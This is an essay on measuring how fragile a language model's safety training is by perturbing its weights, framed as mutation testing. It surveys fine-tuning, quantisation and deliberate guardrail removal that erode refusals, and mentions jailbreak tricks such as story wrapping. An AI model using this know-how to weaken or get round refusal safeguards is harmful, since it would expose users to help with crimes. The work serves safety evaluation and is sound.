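# Weight perturbation as mutation testing for the fragility of safety behaviour

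## Mutation testing in software and safety training in language models

Mutation testing measures how well a set of software tests detects faults. An engineer makes copies of a working program, puts one small fault in each, runs the tests on every copy and counts how many faults they detect. Similarly, anyone with access to a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can make small changes to them. Such changes might provide a way to measure how easily the model's safety training breaks.

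Mutation testing of software dates from 1971, when Richard Lipton described it in a term paper as a student at Carnegie Mellon University. Accounts differ on whether his professor thought it a bad idea or a reasonably clever one that did not merit a dissertation, according to a later researcher quoted in *A Mutation Carol 2* (Lipton, 2022). *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), which people usually cite as the beginning of the method, presented it to working programmers as a way to save effort in testing. *Thanks to Rich* (Lipton, 2023) reports 87 mutation tools for various programming languages.

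In mutation testing, the tester starts with a program and some tests that it passes. A mutation operator is a rule for making a small change, such as "replace one comparison sign with another", and applying it at one place in the program gives a mutant. The tester then runs the tests on the mutant. A test kills the mutant if it gives a different result from the one it gave on the original, and the mutant survives if no test kills it. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, add that the original has to pass every test first, because otherwise the tester has found a bug and should fix it before going on.

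For example, a ticket website that admits only adults might contain the condition `age >= 18`. The programmer has written two tests, one checking that the site rejects a customer aged 17 and one checking that it accepts a customer aged 30. A mutation operator that swaps comparison signs produces five mutants of this line. The table shows each version's answer at three ages.

| Version | Age 17 | Age 30 | Age 18 | Which tests kill it |
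|---|---|---|---|---|
| `age >= 18` (original) | no | yes | yes | |
| `age > 18` | no | yes | no | 18 only |
| `age < 18` | yes | no | no | 17, 30 and 18 |
| `age <= 18` | yes | no | yes | 17 and 30 |
| `age == 18` | no | no | yes | 30 only |
| `age != 18` | yes | yes | no | 17 and 18 |

The two original tests kill four of the five mutants, giving a mutation score of 4/5, or 0.8. The mutant `age > 18` survives because neither test checks the boundary. Adding a test with a customer aged exactly 18 kills it and raises the score to 5/5, or 1.

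A test can run an altered line without detecting the change, as the test at age 30 does with `age > 18`. Offutt and Untch, in *Mutation 2000*, give three conditions for a kill: the test must reach the changed code, the change must produce a wrong value inside the program, and that value must affect the output. The test at age 30 meets only the first, because 30 is both greater than 18 and at least 18, so the altered line gives the same result as the original.

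Some mutants cannot die at all. If ages are whole numbers, a version that reads `age > 17` gives the same answer as the original for every customer who will ever use the site, so no test can tell them apart. This is an equivalent mutant: the text of the program has changed and its behaviour has not. Counting it as a failure of the tests would be unfair, so the score leaves it out. DeMillo (1980), in *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance*, wrote the definition for a program *P* and a test set *T* as

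$$ms(P,T) = \frac{|DM(P,T)|}{|M(P)| - |EM(P)|}$$

where *M(P)* is the set of mutants, *EM(P)* the equivalent ones among them, and *DM(P,T)* the mutants that give a different result from *P* on at least one test. If the tester added `age > 17` to the five mutants above, the top of the fraction would not change, and neither would the bottom, which would be 6 − 1. The catch is that someone has to know which mutants are equivalent, and no general procedure can decide that for every program.

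DeMillo also described how the mutation score would be used. A vendor gives a customer a set of test cases as evidence that a program works. An impartial evaluator computes the mutation score and reports it to the customer, who decides whether to buy. The score measures the quality of the vendor's evidence but doesn't directly give the probability that the program is correct, which DeMillo thought there were compelling reasons to regard as out of reach.

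The score measures how adequate the tests are. In the strictest sense, tests are adequate if every incorrect program would fail at least one of them, but DeMillo noted that this is impossible to achieve except for very simple programs. Mutation testing requires only that the tests distinguish the program from a finite list of alternatives, chosen to contain the kinds of mistakes a programmer is likely to make.

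Passing that weaker standard is informative under two assumptions, which *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) sets out. The first is that the program gives the right answer on all its tests. The second, called the competent programmer hypothesis, is that either this program or some other program close to it is correct. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) quotes the 1978 version, that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct". Now suppose the tests kill every nearby program that behaves differently from the one in hand. If one of those nearby programs were correct, it would also give the right answer on every test, so the tests could not have distinguished it from the program in hand and killed it. The program in hand must therefore be correct.

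A tester can't run every nearby program because there are far too many. The coupling effect is the hypothesis that tests which catch small, simple faults also catch most larger, more complicated ones. If it holds, the tester can use only mutants that contain a single small change. Even then, a program of ordinary size yields so many mutants that the computation required is a persistent complaint. Both hypotheses are empirical claims, one about how people write programs and the other about how faults combine, so they need evidence.

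### Weights, refusal and safety evaluation

A language model is also a program, but the code that runs it is fairly short and similar across models. Its weights determine how it behaves. They are a very long list of numbers, which CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe?* describes as "the parameters that define their behavior". A small model has about a billion weights.

The weights sit in layers. When a user types a request, the program cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a row of numbers. The first layer combines those numbers with its weights, mostly by multiplying and adding, and passes the result to the next layer, and so on. The program uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs all the layers again, until the answer is complete. Developers set the weights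 by training rather than by hand. They show the model examples and shift each weight slightly in whichever direction makes the wanted output more likely.

Developers first train a language model to continue enormous amounts of text, and the resulting model will continue harmful text as readily as any other. They then give it safety training. *Localizing Safety Alignment*, a 2026 study of where refusal is located in a network, lists the usual methods: supervised instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers steer the training; constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the training; and preference-based optimisation, which trains the model towards the better of two answers. Developers most often want safety training to produce refusal, which means that the model declines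 requests such as a request for help with a crime.

Safety training adjusts a model's weights, as all training does, so the model has no condition like `age >= 18` that an engineer could find and read. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that refusal is therefore learned behaviour, which later updates may disturb.

The most common later update is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, and a shop might use its customer correspondence. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, and for small models a consumer graphics card is enough.

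Researchers test whether a model refuses harmful requests by giving it a list of them and counting how many it refuses. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) used SORRY-Bench, a public list of 440 unsafe instructions, with ten in each of 44 categories, from insults and fake news to terrorism and unqualified medical advice. The tested model responds to all 440, and a second language model judges whether each response is a refusal or gives substantial help with the request. The benchmark's creators trained this judge on 2,640 human-labelled responses, and its agreement with human labellers was 81% on a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

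A model's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that it fulfils, so a lower rate is better. If the judge marks 44 answers out of 440 as helpful, the rate is 10%. Fraser and colleagues call the same quantity a harmfulness score. The word "attack" comes from evaluations in which testers also try to trick the model, for example by wrapping the request in a story or adding a string of odd characters. In those evaluations, the rate depends heavily on how hard the testers try. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the list of requests, the tricks, the number of attempts and the judge.

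Safety benchmark scores also vary between runs. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Fraser and colleagues ran the benchmark five times on unchanged models and got different scores each time, with a wider spread for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When they also repeated the fine-tuning, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the computer's random choices), one small model scored 0.73 in one run and 0.82 in another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. The ticket website doesn't vary in this way, because `age > 18` always gives the same answer at 18.

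### What happens to a model after its safety training

A safety evaluation describes one set of weights, but people often go on to run different ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a gentler way to fine-tune, states that safety-trained models are rarely deployed as they are.

Modified models are common on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models there by linking each fine-tuned model to its parent, and found lineages with many descendants. People download these modified models too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers all kinds of models and not only language models, reports that 21% of downloads go to models fine-tuned on example answers and 16% to models given more of the original sort of training. A further 4% go to quantised models, whose weights are rounded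 to fewer digits to save memory. Models that have been through two or more rounds of such changes receive 7% of downloads.

People also merge models, combining the weights of two or more into one with no further training. The simplest method is to average the weights. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that merged language models are often more popular than the models they came from.

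Fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when nobody intends harm. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, from Meta and Mistral, on two standard collections of harmless questions and answers, using versions without any safety-related questions. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case. As a control, they fine-tuned the Meta model on the same questions but replaced the human answers with ones the model had written itself, so that the procedure was the same but there was very little new to learn. The damage was much smaller, and after one round of training on one of the collections the model was a little safer than before. What the new training teaches therefore seems to matter, not only that the weights have moved, which is a problem for imitating fine-tuning with random changes.

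Compressing a model can erode its refusals even without retraining. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports this effect both from rounding the weights to 4 bits each and from pruning the model by setting its smallest weights to zero.

Some people also remove the safeguards on purpose. Fraser and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which a group of models refused all unsafe instructions before cheap fine-tuning on harmful examples, and about 1% of them afterwards. CFG counts thousands of versions of advanced models on Hugging Face from which someone has deliberately removed the guardrails.

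A model that passes its safety evaluation today may fail it after a change that its developer never sees. Software engineers routinely check for this kind of failure with regression tests, rerunning the old tests after every change. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists safety regression tests among the defences against harmful fine-tuning, and whoever changes a model should run them. But a regression test requires the changed model, and a developer deciding whether to release the weights has only the original.

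Two models with the same attack success rate might differ a good deal in how far their weights can move before they stop refusing harmful requests, and a single evaluation of each would not reveal this. A developer might detect the difference before release by making many copies of each model, perturbing the weights of each copy slightly, and running the safety evaluation on every one. Each copy is a mutant in the 1978 sense, a working original with a small deliberate change, and the harmful requests serve as the tests.

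## Whether a mutant grades the tests or the model

Suppose the developer makes 200 perturbed copies, runs a short list of harmful requests on each, and finds 45 copies that fulfil requests the original refused. This is a good sign for the list, because it detected 45 changes in behaviour, but a worrying sign for the model, because small changes to its weights were enough to undo its refusals.

In classical mutation testing, the tester presumes that the original works and the mutants are faulty, so every mutant the tests kill counts in their favour. A fragility measure instead counts every damaged copy against the model.

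A killed mutant is also not necessarily damaged. In software, any difference from the original kills a mutant, but a perturbed copy of a model is damaged only if it has lost safety behaviour that the original had. A copy that refuses more harmful requests than the original is different but would not count as damaged. How much loss counts as damage needs a separate rule. For now, we assume that a reference evaluation, larger and more careful than the short list, determines which copies are damaged.

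### Two scores from the same 200 copies

Say the reference evaluation finds 60 of the 200 copies damaged, and the short list catches 45 of those 60. The two quantities are

$$\text{adequacy} = \frac{\text{damaged mutants that the tests catch}}{\text{damaged mutants}} \qquad \text{fragility} = \frac{\text{damaged mutants}}{\text{all mutants drawn}}$$

The adequacy of the tests is 45/60, or 75%, and the fragility of the model is 60/200, or 30%. A developer without a reference evaluation can compute only 45/200, or 22.5%, which is the product of adequacy and fragility (0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225). Quite different combinations of model and tests can produce the same product, so it measures neither.

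| | Damaged, of 200 | Caught | Adequacy | Fragility | Caught / all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 60 | 45 | 75% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Fragile model, weak tests | 100 | 45 | 45% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Sturdier model, strong tests | 50 | 45 | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |

The table assumes that the short list raises no false alarms. If it also flagged some undamaged copies, the last column would rise even though the model was no more fragile. Because of sampling error, the 30%, which is based on 200 copies, could be off by about six percentage points either way, and the 75%, which is based on only 60, could be off by eleven.

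Fragility also depends on which changes the tester makes, since larger changes will usually damage more copies of the same model. The tester therefore has to state the distribution of changes, meaning which changes are possible and how likely each one is. The tester also has to keep every mutant drawn from that distribution, including the badly damaged ones.

Someone grading tests can discard mutants that someone measuring fragility should keep. *DeepMutation* (2018), an early method for mutating image classifiers, has an operator that adds Gaussian noise to weights, much as a fragility test would. It discards any mutant whose error rate is too high, on the ground that it behaves too differently from the original. That is reasonable for grading test data, because almost any test would catch such a mutant, but a fragility measure that did the same would lose its worst results.

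Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, show how much the choice of mutants can also change the adequacy score. They used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, each with a few base tests (7.7 on average) and an extended suite about eighty times as large, which served as the reference. Among the mutants from a conventional rule-based tool, the base tests killed 1,473 and the extended suite caught another 126, which puts the adequacy of the base tests at 92%. They then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, the base tests and asked it for one mutant per problem that those tests would miss. The base tests killed 4 of these and the extended suite caught another 144, which puts the adequacy of the same tests at 3% by the same formula.

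Mutants written to evade the tests are useful for finding gaps in the tests, but they can't be used to calculate a fragility score because they aren't drawn from a distribution anyone could specify.

### What a surviving mutant can mean

In the example, 155 of the 200 copies survive the short list. Fifteen are damaged copies that the list missed, which is evidence of weak tests. The other 140 also pass the reference evaluation. Some of those will have changed in ways that leave refusal intact, which is evidence of a sturdy model, and some may be equivalent mutants.

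The adequacy formula leaves out both kinds of undamaged copy. The fragility formula keeps them in the denominator, because a change that does no harm is evidence against fragility. That evidence is weak if the change was too small to do anything, which is another reason to state the distribution of changes.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found the same ambiguity in a different system. They studied a gateway that screens the text AI agents exchange with outside tools for hidden hostile instructions. One stage, a small neural classifier, decides whether borderline inputs are malicious. Their mutants only overwrite the classifier's verdict, for instance by making it always "malicious" or always "benign". The test suite is a benchmark of 25,000 prompts.

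They give three explanations for a mutant that survives. The classifier's verdict may hardly affect the gateway's output, the classifier may be no better than chance, or the benchmark may be too weak to show the difference. Only the last is a fault in the tests. In their own gateway, the main problem was that the verdict rarely affected the output. Of the 7,453 prompts that reached the classifier, its verdict could change the outcome for only 152, because the gateway blocks most unresolved inputs anyway.

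The benchmark also killed a mutant that was better than the original. When they fixed the verdict at "malicious", 12 decisions changed, and all 12 were improvements.

### The reference evaluation is also a test suite

The reference evaluation is only a longer list of requests with a better judge, so it will miss some damage, and then the fragility and adequacy scores will both be wrong. Suppose that 70 of the 200 copies were really damaged and that the reference and the short list both missed the same ten. True fragility would be 35% instead of 30%, and true adequacy would be 45/70, or 64%, instead of 75%, so both the model and the tests would look better than they are.

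This does happen with large suites. Across HumanEval and a second benchmark, 65 of Gemini's mutants passed both the base tests and the extended suite. One member of Kiele and colleagues' team checked all 65 by hand and judged 49 to be real bugs, 9 equivalent and 7 ambiguous. The extended suite had caught 443 others that passed the base tests, so it found about 90% of the real bugs the base tests missed. That makes it a decent reference for mutants designed to be hard to catch, but not ground truth.

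A tester can at least put bounds on the error. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) graded the automatic check in a benchmark for AI-written GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. After discarding duplicates, known equivalents and mutants that did not compile, they had 8,253 left. They counted a mutant only if they had a kill witness for it, meaning a specific valid input on which it demonstrably fails. That left 7,384, of which the check caught 6,136, or 83.1%. The 869 mutants without a witness could be harmless or could be faults that nobody had managed to expose. The true rate is therefore between 74.3%, if all of them are real faults, and 83.1%, if none are.

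The equivalent for a language model would be a harmful request that the original refuses and the copy fulfils, with a person confirming that the answer really is harmful. This confirmation is needed because a reference can also indicate damage that isn't there. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) reworded 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench into 1,836 variants and gave these to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A majority vote of three automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with a variant. Three researchers checked every case for whether the new wording kept the harmful intent and whether the answer truly complied, and they confirmed 19.

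So about 8% of the 3,672 answers were false alarms. An error of that size could determine the verdict on a copy with slight damage or none, though it would hardly matter for a badly damaged copy that fulfils half of all harmful requests.

Mutation testing can also measure how well a judge detects defects. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model judges reported 82.4% of the defects planted in software design diagrams. A developer could test a safety reference similarly by running it on models whose guardrails have been deliberately removed.

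None of this removes the objection, and I doubt anything could, because adequacy here means agreement with a better test, and fragility means damage that the better test can detect. Any report of either score should describe that test. DeMillo accepted much the same limit for software when he settled for tests that are adequate relative to a finite list of mutants.

### Keeping the model and the tests apart

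Mutation testing requires the tester to know which part is the program and which is the test, and this is less clear in machine learning. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) compares training to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and revise the program until it passes. In this comparison, the training examples are the tests, the training algorithm is the programmer, and the model is the program. Once the model fits well enough, its developers check it on held-out examples, which act as another test suite.

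On this view, several published mutation operators change the wrong thing. One of *DeepMutation*'s operators mislabels some training examples and then retrains the model. Panichella and Liem consider this a change to the tests, whereas classical mutation testing changes only the production code (the program that people will run). Operators that edit the training script, say by removing a layer, are ambiguous, because the script could be the program or a specification for it. They think only changes to the model after training clearly fit the classical scheme, although they doubt that the two hypotheses behind mutation testing carry over.

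When a safety-trained model is perturbed, its weights are the production code being mutated. The test code is the requests, any tricks for getting round refusals, the judge and the threshold for damage, all of which have to stay the same for every copy. The tester also has to say what system is under test. If a separate filter blocks harmful answers before the user sees them, a badly damaged copy might pass every test, and the score would measure the model and filter together.

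In *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025) set post-training operators aside as impractical because they generally do not reflect real faults in neural networks. This objection is about realism and is compatible with what Panichella and Liem say about fit. It has less force for safety training, because people do change the weights afterwards, by fine-tuning or quantisation. Whether random noise resembles those changes is an empirical question.

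### Grading the program in ordinary software

Software engineers have used mutants to grade a program before. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, borrowed the idea from biology, where mutational robustness is an organism's ability to keep its traits when its genes mutate. For a program *P*, a test suite *T* and a set of mutation operators *M*, they define it as

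$$MutRB(P,T,M) = \frac{\text{mutants of } P \text{ under } M \text{ that compile and pass } T}{\text{all mutants of } P \text{ under } M}$$

This is one minus fragility, with *T* as the reference evaluation. They call a mutant that passes neutral.

The experiment covered 22 programs: four sorting routines, four programs from a research benchmark with very thorough tests, and 14 real software projects. The operators copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code at random, and each produced at least 200 variants of every program. The team changed only code that the tests run, because a change anywhere else would automatically pass the tests and inflate the score. On average 36.8% of the mutants were neutral, and the lowest share for any program was 21.2%.

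The researchers recognised that weak tests could produce the same result. Average robustness was 26.7% for the sorting routines, whose tests ran every line, 29.8% for the benchmark programs, and 43.7% for the real projects, whose tests ran well under half of the code. They conclude that poor tests do not fully explain the neutral mutants, which seems right. But extremely weak tests can raise the score a great deal. Bubble sort, one of the sorting routines, scored about 26% with its full tests and 84.8% when the same program only had to compile and run without crashing.

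Schulte and colleagues also examined 35 neutral mutants of bubble sort by hand. All of them still sorted correctly, but at least 29 were not equivalent to the original. For instance, twelve printed different spacing and ten changed internal variables without consequence. A classical mutation tester would want new tests to kill those 29, but they point out that such tests would reject correct programs. The same problem comes up constantly with language models. A perturbed copy that declines a request in different words is not equivalent to the original, but it has still declined, so a test of safety behaviour should not kill it for its wording.

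### Two literatures that have developed apart

In software engineering, planting faults to study the system is called fault injection. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a paper on cloud software, notes that the technique resembles mutation testing but has a different goal. Fault-injection studies examine whether the system detects a planted fault, contains it, or lets it spread.

Mutation testing of neural networks has mostly been used to grade the tests. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) object in *D-Score* that the resulting scores show how many altered models a test set can detect but give no clear insight into whether the model itself is trustworthy. They used a mutation operator to score the model instead, deleting blocks of neurons from image classifiers and recording how much accuracy fell each time. They combined those results with tests on shifted images to measure robustness.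 They did not test refusal.

Safety researchers have perturbed models to grade the models themselves. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) shifted the internal states of safety-trained models (the numbers passed between layers) and found that minor shifts could trigger unsafe responses. Other researchers perturb the weights and publish fragility scores.

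The closest work, a study by Moshood and colleagues, applies mutation testing by name to a model's safety behaviour, but it mutates the requests. Under Panichella and Liem's rule, that changes the test code, not the production code. As of December 2026, no published study appears to mutate the weights of a safety-trained model and call it mutation testing. Fragility scores therefore do not routinely come with an adequacy score for the requests used to measure them, so a low fragility score may mean that the model is sturdy or that the requests miss most of the damage.

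## Ways of changing the weights, and how large a small change is

A fragility score depends on the distribution of weight changes, so the tester has to choose a mutation operator and the size of its changes before making any mutated copies. In a program, swapping one comparison sign for another has a natural size because it alters a single symbol. Changes to weights have no such unit, and researchers measure them in several incompatible ways.

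### Operators for image classifiers

In 2018, the frameworks DeepMutation and MuNN adapted mutation testing to neural networks. Both papers used small image classifiers. The three networks in *DeepMutation* had between 108,000 and 1.15 million weights.

Most of the operators act on neurons, the units that make up a layer. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and another learned number, its bias, and passes the total through a fixed function, its activation function. The table lists the operators that change a model after training.

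| Operator | Framework | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | DeepMutation | Replaces a weight *w* with a random draw centred on *w*, with a standard deviation that the user sets |
| Weight shuffling | DeepMutation | Shuffles the incoming weights of one neuron |
| Neuron effect blocking | DeepMutation | Sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero, so later layers receive nothing from it |
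| Neuron activation inverse | DeepMutation | Flips the sign of a neuron's total before the activation function |
| Neuron switch | DeepMutation | Makes two neurons in the same layer exchange roles |
| Layer deactivation | DeepMutation | Cancels the effect of a whole layer |
| Layer addition | DeepMutation | Inserts a new layer or a second copy of an existing one |
| Activation function removal | DeepMutation | Drops the activation function from a whole layer |
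| Change weight value | MuNN | Changes one or more weights |
| Change bias value | MuNN | Changes one or more biases |
| Delete input neuron | MuNN | Deletes a neuron from the first layer |
| Delete hidden neuron | MuNN | Deletes a neuron from a layer between input and output |
| Change activation function | MuNN | Gives a layer a different activation function |

Some of these operators soon proved redundant or useless. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, treated MuNN's weight operator as a form of Gaussian fuzzing and its two deletion operators as forms of neuron effect blocking. They tried the remaining operators on five networks at many settings. For each operator, they looked for the setting at which the full test set began to kill the mutants and the setting at which the mutants became trivial (killed by even the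 weakest test set). The full test set never killed a mutant with changed biases.

The useful range of the other operators could be narrow. On three of the five networks, the tests could kill mutants with shuffled weights when the operator changed just 0.1% of neurons, and at 0.5% those mutants were trivial. Gaussian fuzzing had no detectable effect until it changed 25% of the weights, and its mutants became trivial somewhere between 50% and 100%. DeepMutation had used 1% for both operators, which on those three networks would be too much for shuffling and, unless the noise was much stronger, far too little for fuzzing.

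The layer operators had problems too. In *MuFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) examined DeepMutation++, a later version of the tool. Its layer-removal operator needs a layer whose input and output have the same shape. In practice, only dropout layers qualified, and these switch off random neurons during training but are inactive afterwards. Removing them from a classifier of handwritten digits changed none of its predictions. Adding a layer to the same classifier had a drastic effect, with some of the twenty mutants right and others wrong on 99.88% of the training images. The figure was 99.97% for activation inverse and 0.28% for Gaussian fuzzing.

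*Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses only four of DeepMutation's operators, namely Gaussian fuzzing, weight shuffling, neuron effect blocking and activation inverse. It leaves out the others as likely to produce trivial mutants.

DeepMutation and DeepMutation++ define Gaussian fuzzing differently. DeepMutation adds noise to the weight. DeepMutation++ multiplies the weight by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise, and then clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. With multiplication, a weight of 0.5 moves on average ten times as far as a weight of 0.05, and a weight of zero never moves. If ε falls below −1, the weight changes sign, which Kim and colleagues consider a very large change for a mutation meant to be small.

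They propose a gentler operator, the weight inhibitor, which multiplies a random 5% of the weights by 1 − λ, with λ between 0 and 1, so the weights shrink but never change sign. A binary search finds a λ at which the tests only just kill the mutant. These mutants help tell strong tests from weak ones. Like mutants written to evade the tests, they would be a poor basis for a fragility score, although the value of λ would itself indicate how much change the model can take.

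### Operators for language models

A language model with seven or eight billion weights has around 200 million in each layer, arranged in several large tables called tensors. Researchers who perturb such models usually change a whole layer or the whole model at once, and rarely change single neurons.

The simplest operator adds noise of the same size to every weight:

$$w' = w + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

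Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this operator on safety-trained models. Its drawback is that typical weight size differs between tensors. A σ of 0.003 is 30% of a typical weight in a tensor where weights are around 0.01, but 7.5% in one where they are around 0.04, so the first tensor takes most of the damage only because its weights are smaller.

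Scaling the noise to each tensor avoids this, because every tensor then changes in the same proportion. The tester measures each tensor's root-mean-square weight (the square root of the average squared weight) and sets the noise to a chosen fraction of it, say 10%.

A tester can also add noise to one layer at a time. Liu and colleagues did this for every layer and measured how much worse the model became on safety training data, to find the layers where its safety behaviour was most sensitive.

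Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, used a random direction scaled to each layer. The length, or norm, of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. For each layer *i*, with weights θ, the tester draws as many Gaussian random numbers *d* as the layer has weights, divides them by their norm, multiplies them by the norm of the layer's weights, and adds α times the result:

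$$\hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}\,\lVert \theta_i \rVert, \qquad \theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha\,\hat d_i$$

α is therefore the length of the change to a layer as a fraction of the length of the layer's weights, so at α = 0.1 the change is one tenth as long as the weights. The proportion varies between individual weights, because every weight in a layer receives noise of the same typical size. Large weights change by a small fraction of their value, while weights near zero may change by several times theirs. If the layer's weights are spread around zero in a bell curve, about 3% of them change sign at α = 0.1 and about 15% at α = 0.5.

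Peng and colleagues scale by layer because a network can behave the same with larger weights in one layer and smaller ones in another, so raw sizes are hard to compare between models. They kept α between −0.5 and 0.5 because they found that changes of more than half the weights' norm left models "completely broken".

They also combined two random directions, each with its own multiplier. In billions of dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular, so the Pythagorean theorem gives the size of the combined change. With both multipliers at 0.5, the total change is about 0.71 of the model's norm, well above the limit they set for a single direction.

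Interpolation replaces the random direction with a line to a second model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,(\theta' - \theta)$$

Interpolating between two models gives the first at α = 0, the second at α = 1, and a blend in between. Peng and colleagues used this to move from Meta's LLaMA2-7B, which had no safety training, to its safety-trained chat version. Here α now means a fraction of the distance between the two models. If a fine-tuned model differs from its parent by only 2% of the norm, α = 0.5 changes the weights by 1% of the norm, fifty times less than α = 0.5 in a random direction.

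Quantisation rounds the weights. With 4 bits, each weight takes one of 16 values. Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.06 to 0.06 with a root-mean-square size of 0.02. Sixteen evenly spaced values are 0.008 apart, so no weight moves by more than 0.004, and the typical rounding error is about 0.0023, or 12% of the typical weight. This is close in relative size to a random direction at α = 0.1. Liu and colleagues tested two versions. W4A16 rounds the weights to 4 bits and keeps activations, the numbers passed between layers, at 16 bits. W4A4 rounds both to 4 bits, so some of its effect comes from the rounded activations rather than the changed weights.

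Interpolation and quantisation each produce one mutant for a given setting. To calculate the share of damaged mutants, a tester would need something to sample from, such as a collection of fine-tuned models or a list of quantisation methods with a probability for each.

People can also select parts of a model for their role in refusal and remove them. Because this attack is targeted, its result isn't an estimate of what a random change would do.

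### Converting one noise level into another

Suppose a tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight of a model with 7.6 billion weights. That sounds tiny. The square of each change averages σ², so the squares of *n* changes add up to about *n*σ², and the length of the whole change is

$$\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \approx \sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.003 \times \sqrt{7.6 \times 10^9} \approx 260$$

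With so many weights the random variation averages out, and every mutant drawn this way has almost exactly the same length.

Whether 260 is large depends on the length of the model's own weight vector. If the root-mean-square weight is 0.02, that length is about 1,740, and the noise is 15% of it. Dividing the fixed noise level by the root-mean-square weight gives the same relative size (0.003 / 0.02 = 15%). If the root-mean-square weight is similar in every layer, this corresponds to α = 0.15 in the layer-scaled formula.

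Different measures of size can rank the same changes differently. The table compares three invented cases: the noise just described, noise on every weight of a smaller model (one billion weights of typical size 0.04), and stronger noise on one 200-million-weight layer of the large model.

| Change | Noise per weight | Total length | Share of the whole model's length | Share of the changed weights' length |
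|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the large model | 0.003 | 260 | 15% | 15% |
| All of the small model | 0.004 | 126 | 10% | 10% |
| One layer of the large model | 0.010 | 141 | 8% | 50% |

Each column puts the three changes in a different order. The noise in one layer is the largest change per weight but the smallest as a share of the whole model. If one paper reported only the noise per weight and another only the relative size, their results could differ on which model was more fragile just because the two studies applied different amounts of noise.

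To interpret a published noise level, a reader therefore also needs to know how many weights the tester changed, their typical size, and whether the noise was fixed or scaled. Liu and colleagues, for example, label their levels of weight noise σ = 1, 1.5 and 2. At σ = 1, the perplexity of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose modestly from 8.3 to 10.4. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on weights of a few hundredths would have made the model produce gibberish, so these levels must be in some other unit and can't be compared directly with a σ of 0.003.

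### What counts as one small change

One changed symbol made the ticket website turn away every customer aged 18, but changing one weight out of several billion seldom has any visible effect. A tester who changed one weight at a time would therefore get many mutants that behave like the original.

Panichella and Liem list the definition of "a small mutant" among the field's open questions. Retraining a model on the same data can produce very different weights even without any mutation. A small training step may affect many weights, while other small changes may go unnoticed unless the tester makes them in many places at once. Neurons also differ in importance, so deleting one may have a much larger effect than deleting another.

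A training step that shifts each of the model's 7.6 billion weights by 0.00001 has a total length of about 0.9, roughly 300 times shorter than the noise above. The change is very small by length, even though it alters every weight. A change of the same length to a single weight would move it by 0.9, more than forty times its typical size. Which of these is the simpler mutant depends on whether we count changed weights or measure length.

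This matters for the coupling effect, because adding noise to a whole model changes billions of weights at once, so there is no obvious simple fault to start from. The nearest substitute is a change of small relative size, but where to set the limit for "small" is a choice. Testing a range of sizes and reporting the result at each, as Peng and colleagues did in 20 steps along each direction, at least makes that choice visible.

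### Learning an operator from training mistakes

People designed all the operators above by hand. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) instead trained a neural network to work out the weight changes. They started with mistakes in the training program that studies of real bugs had recorded, such as a poor learning rate or a missing activation function. For each pair of original and faulty models, they retrained the model with one of these mistakes and subtracted the original weights to find how far the mistake had moved each one. They fixed the random seeds so that each weight in the faulty model corresponded to the same weight in the original. The 25,252 pairs came from 71 small classifiers and 11 kinds of mistake.

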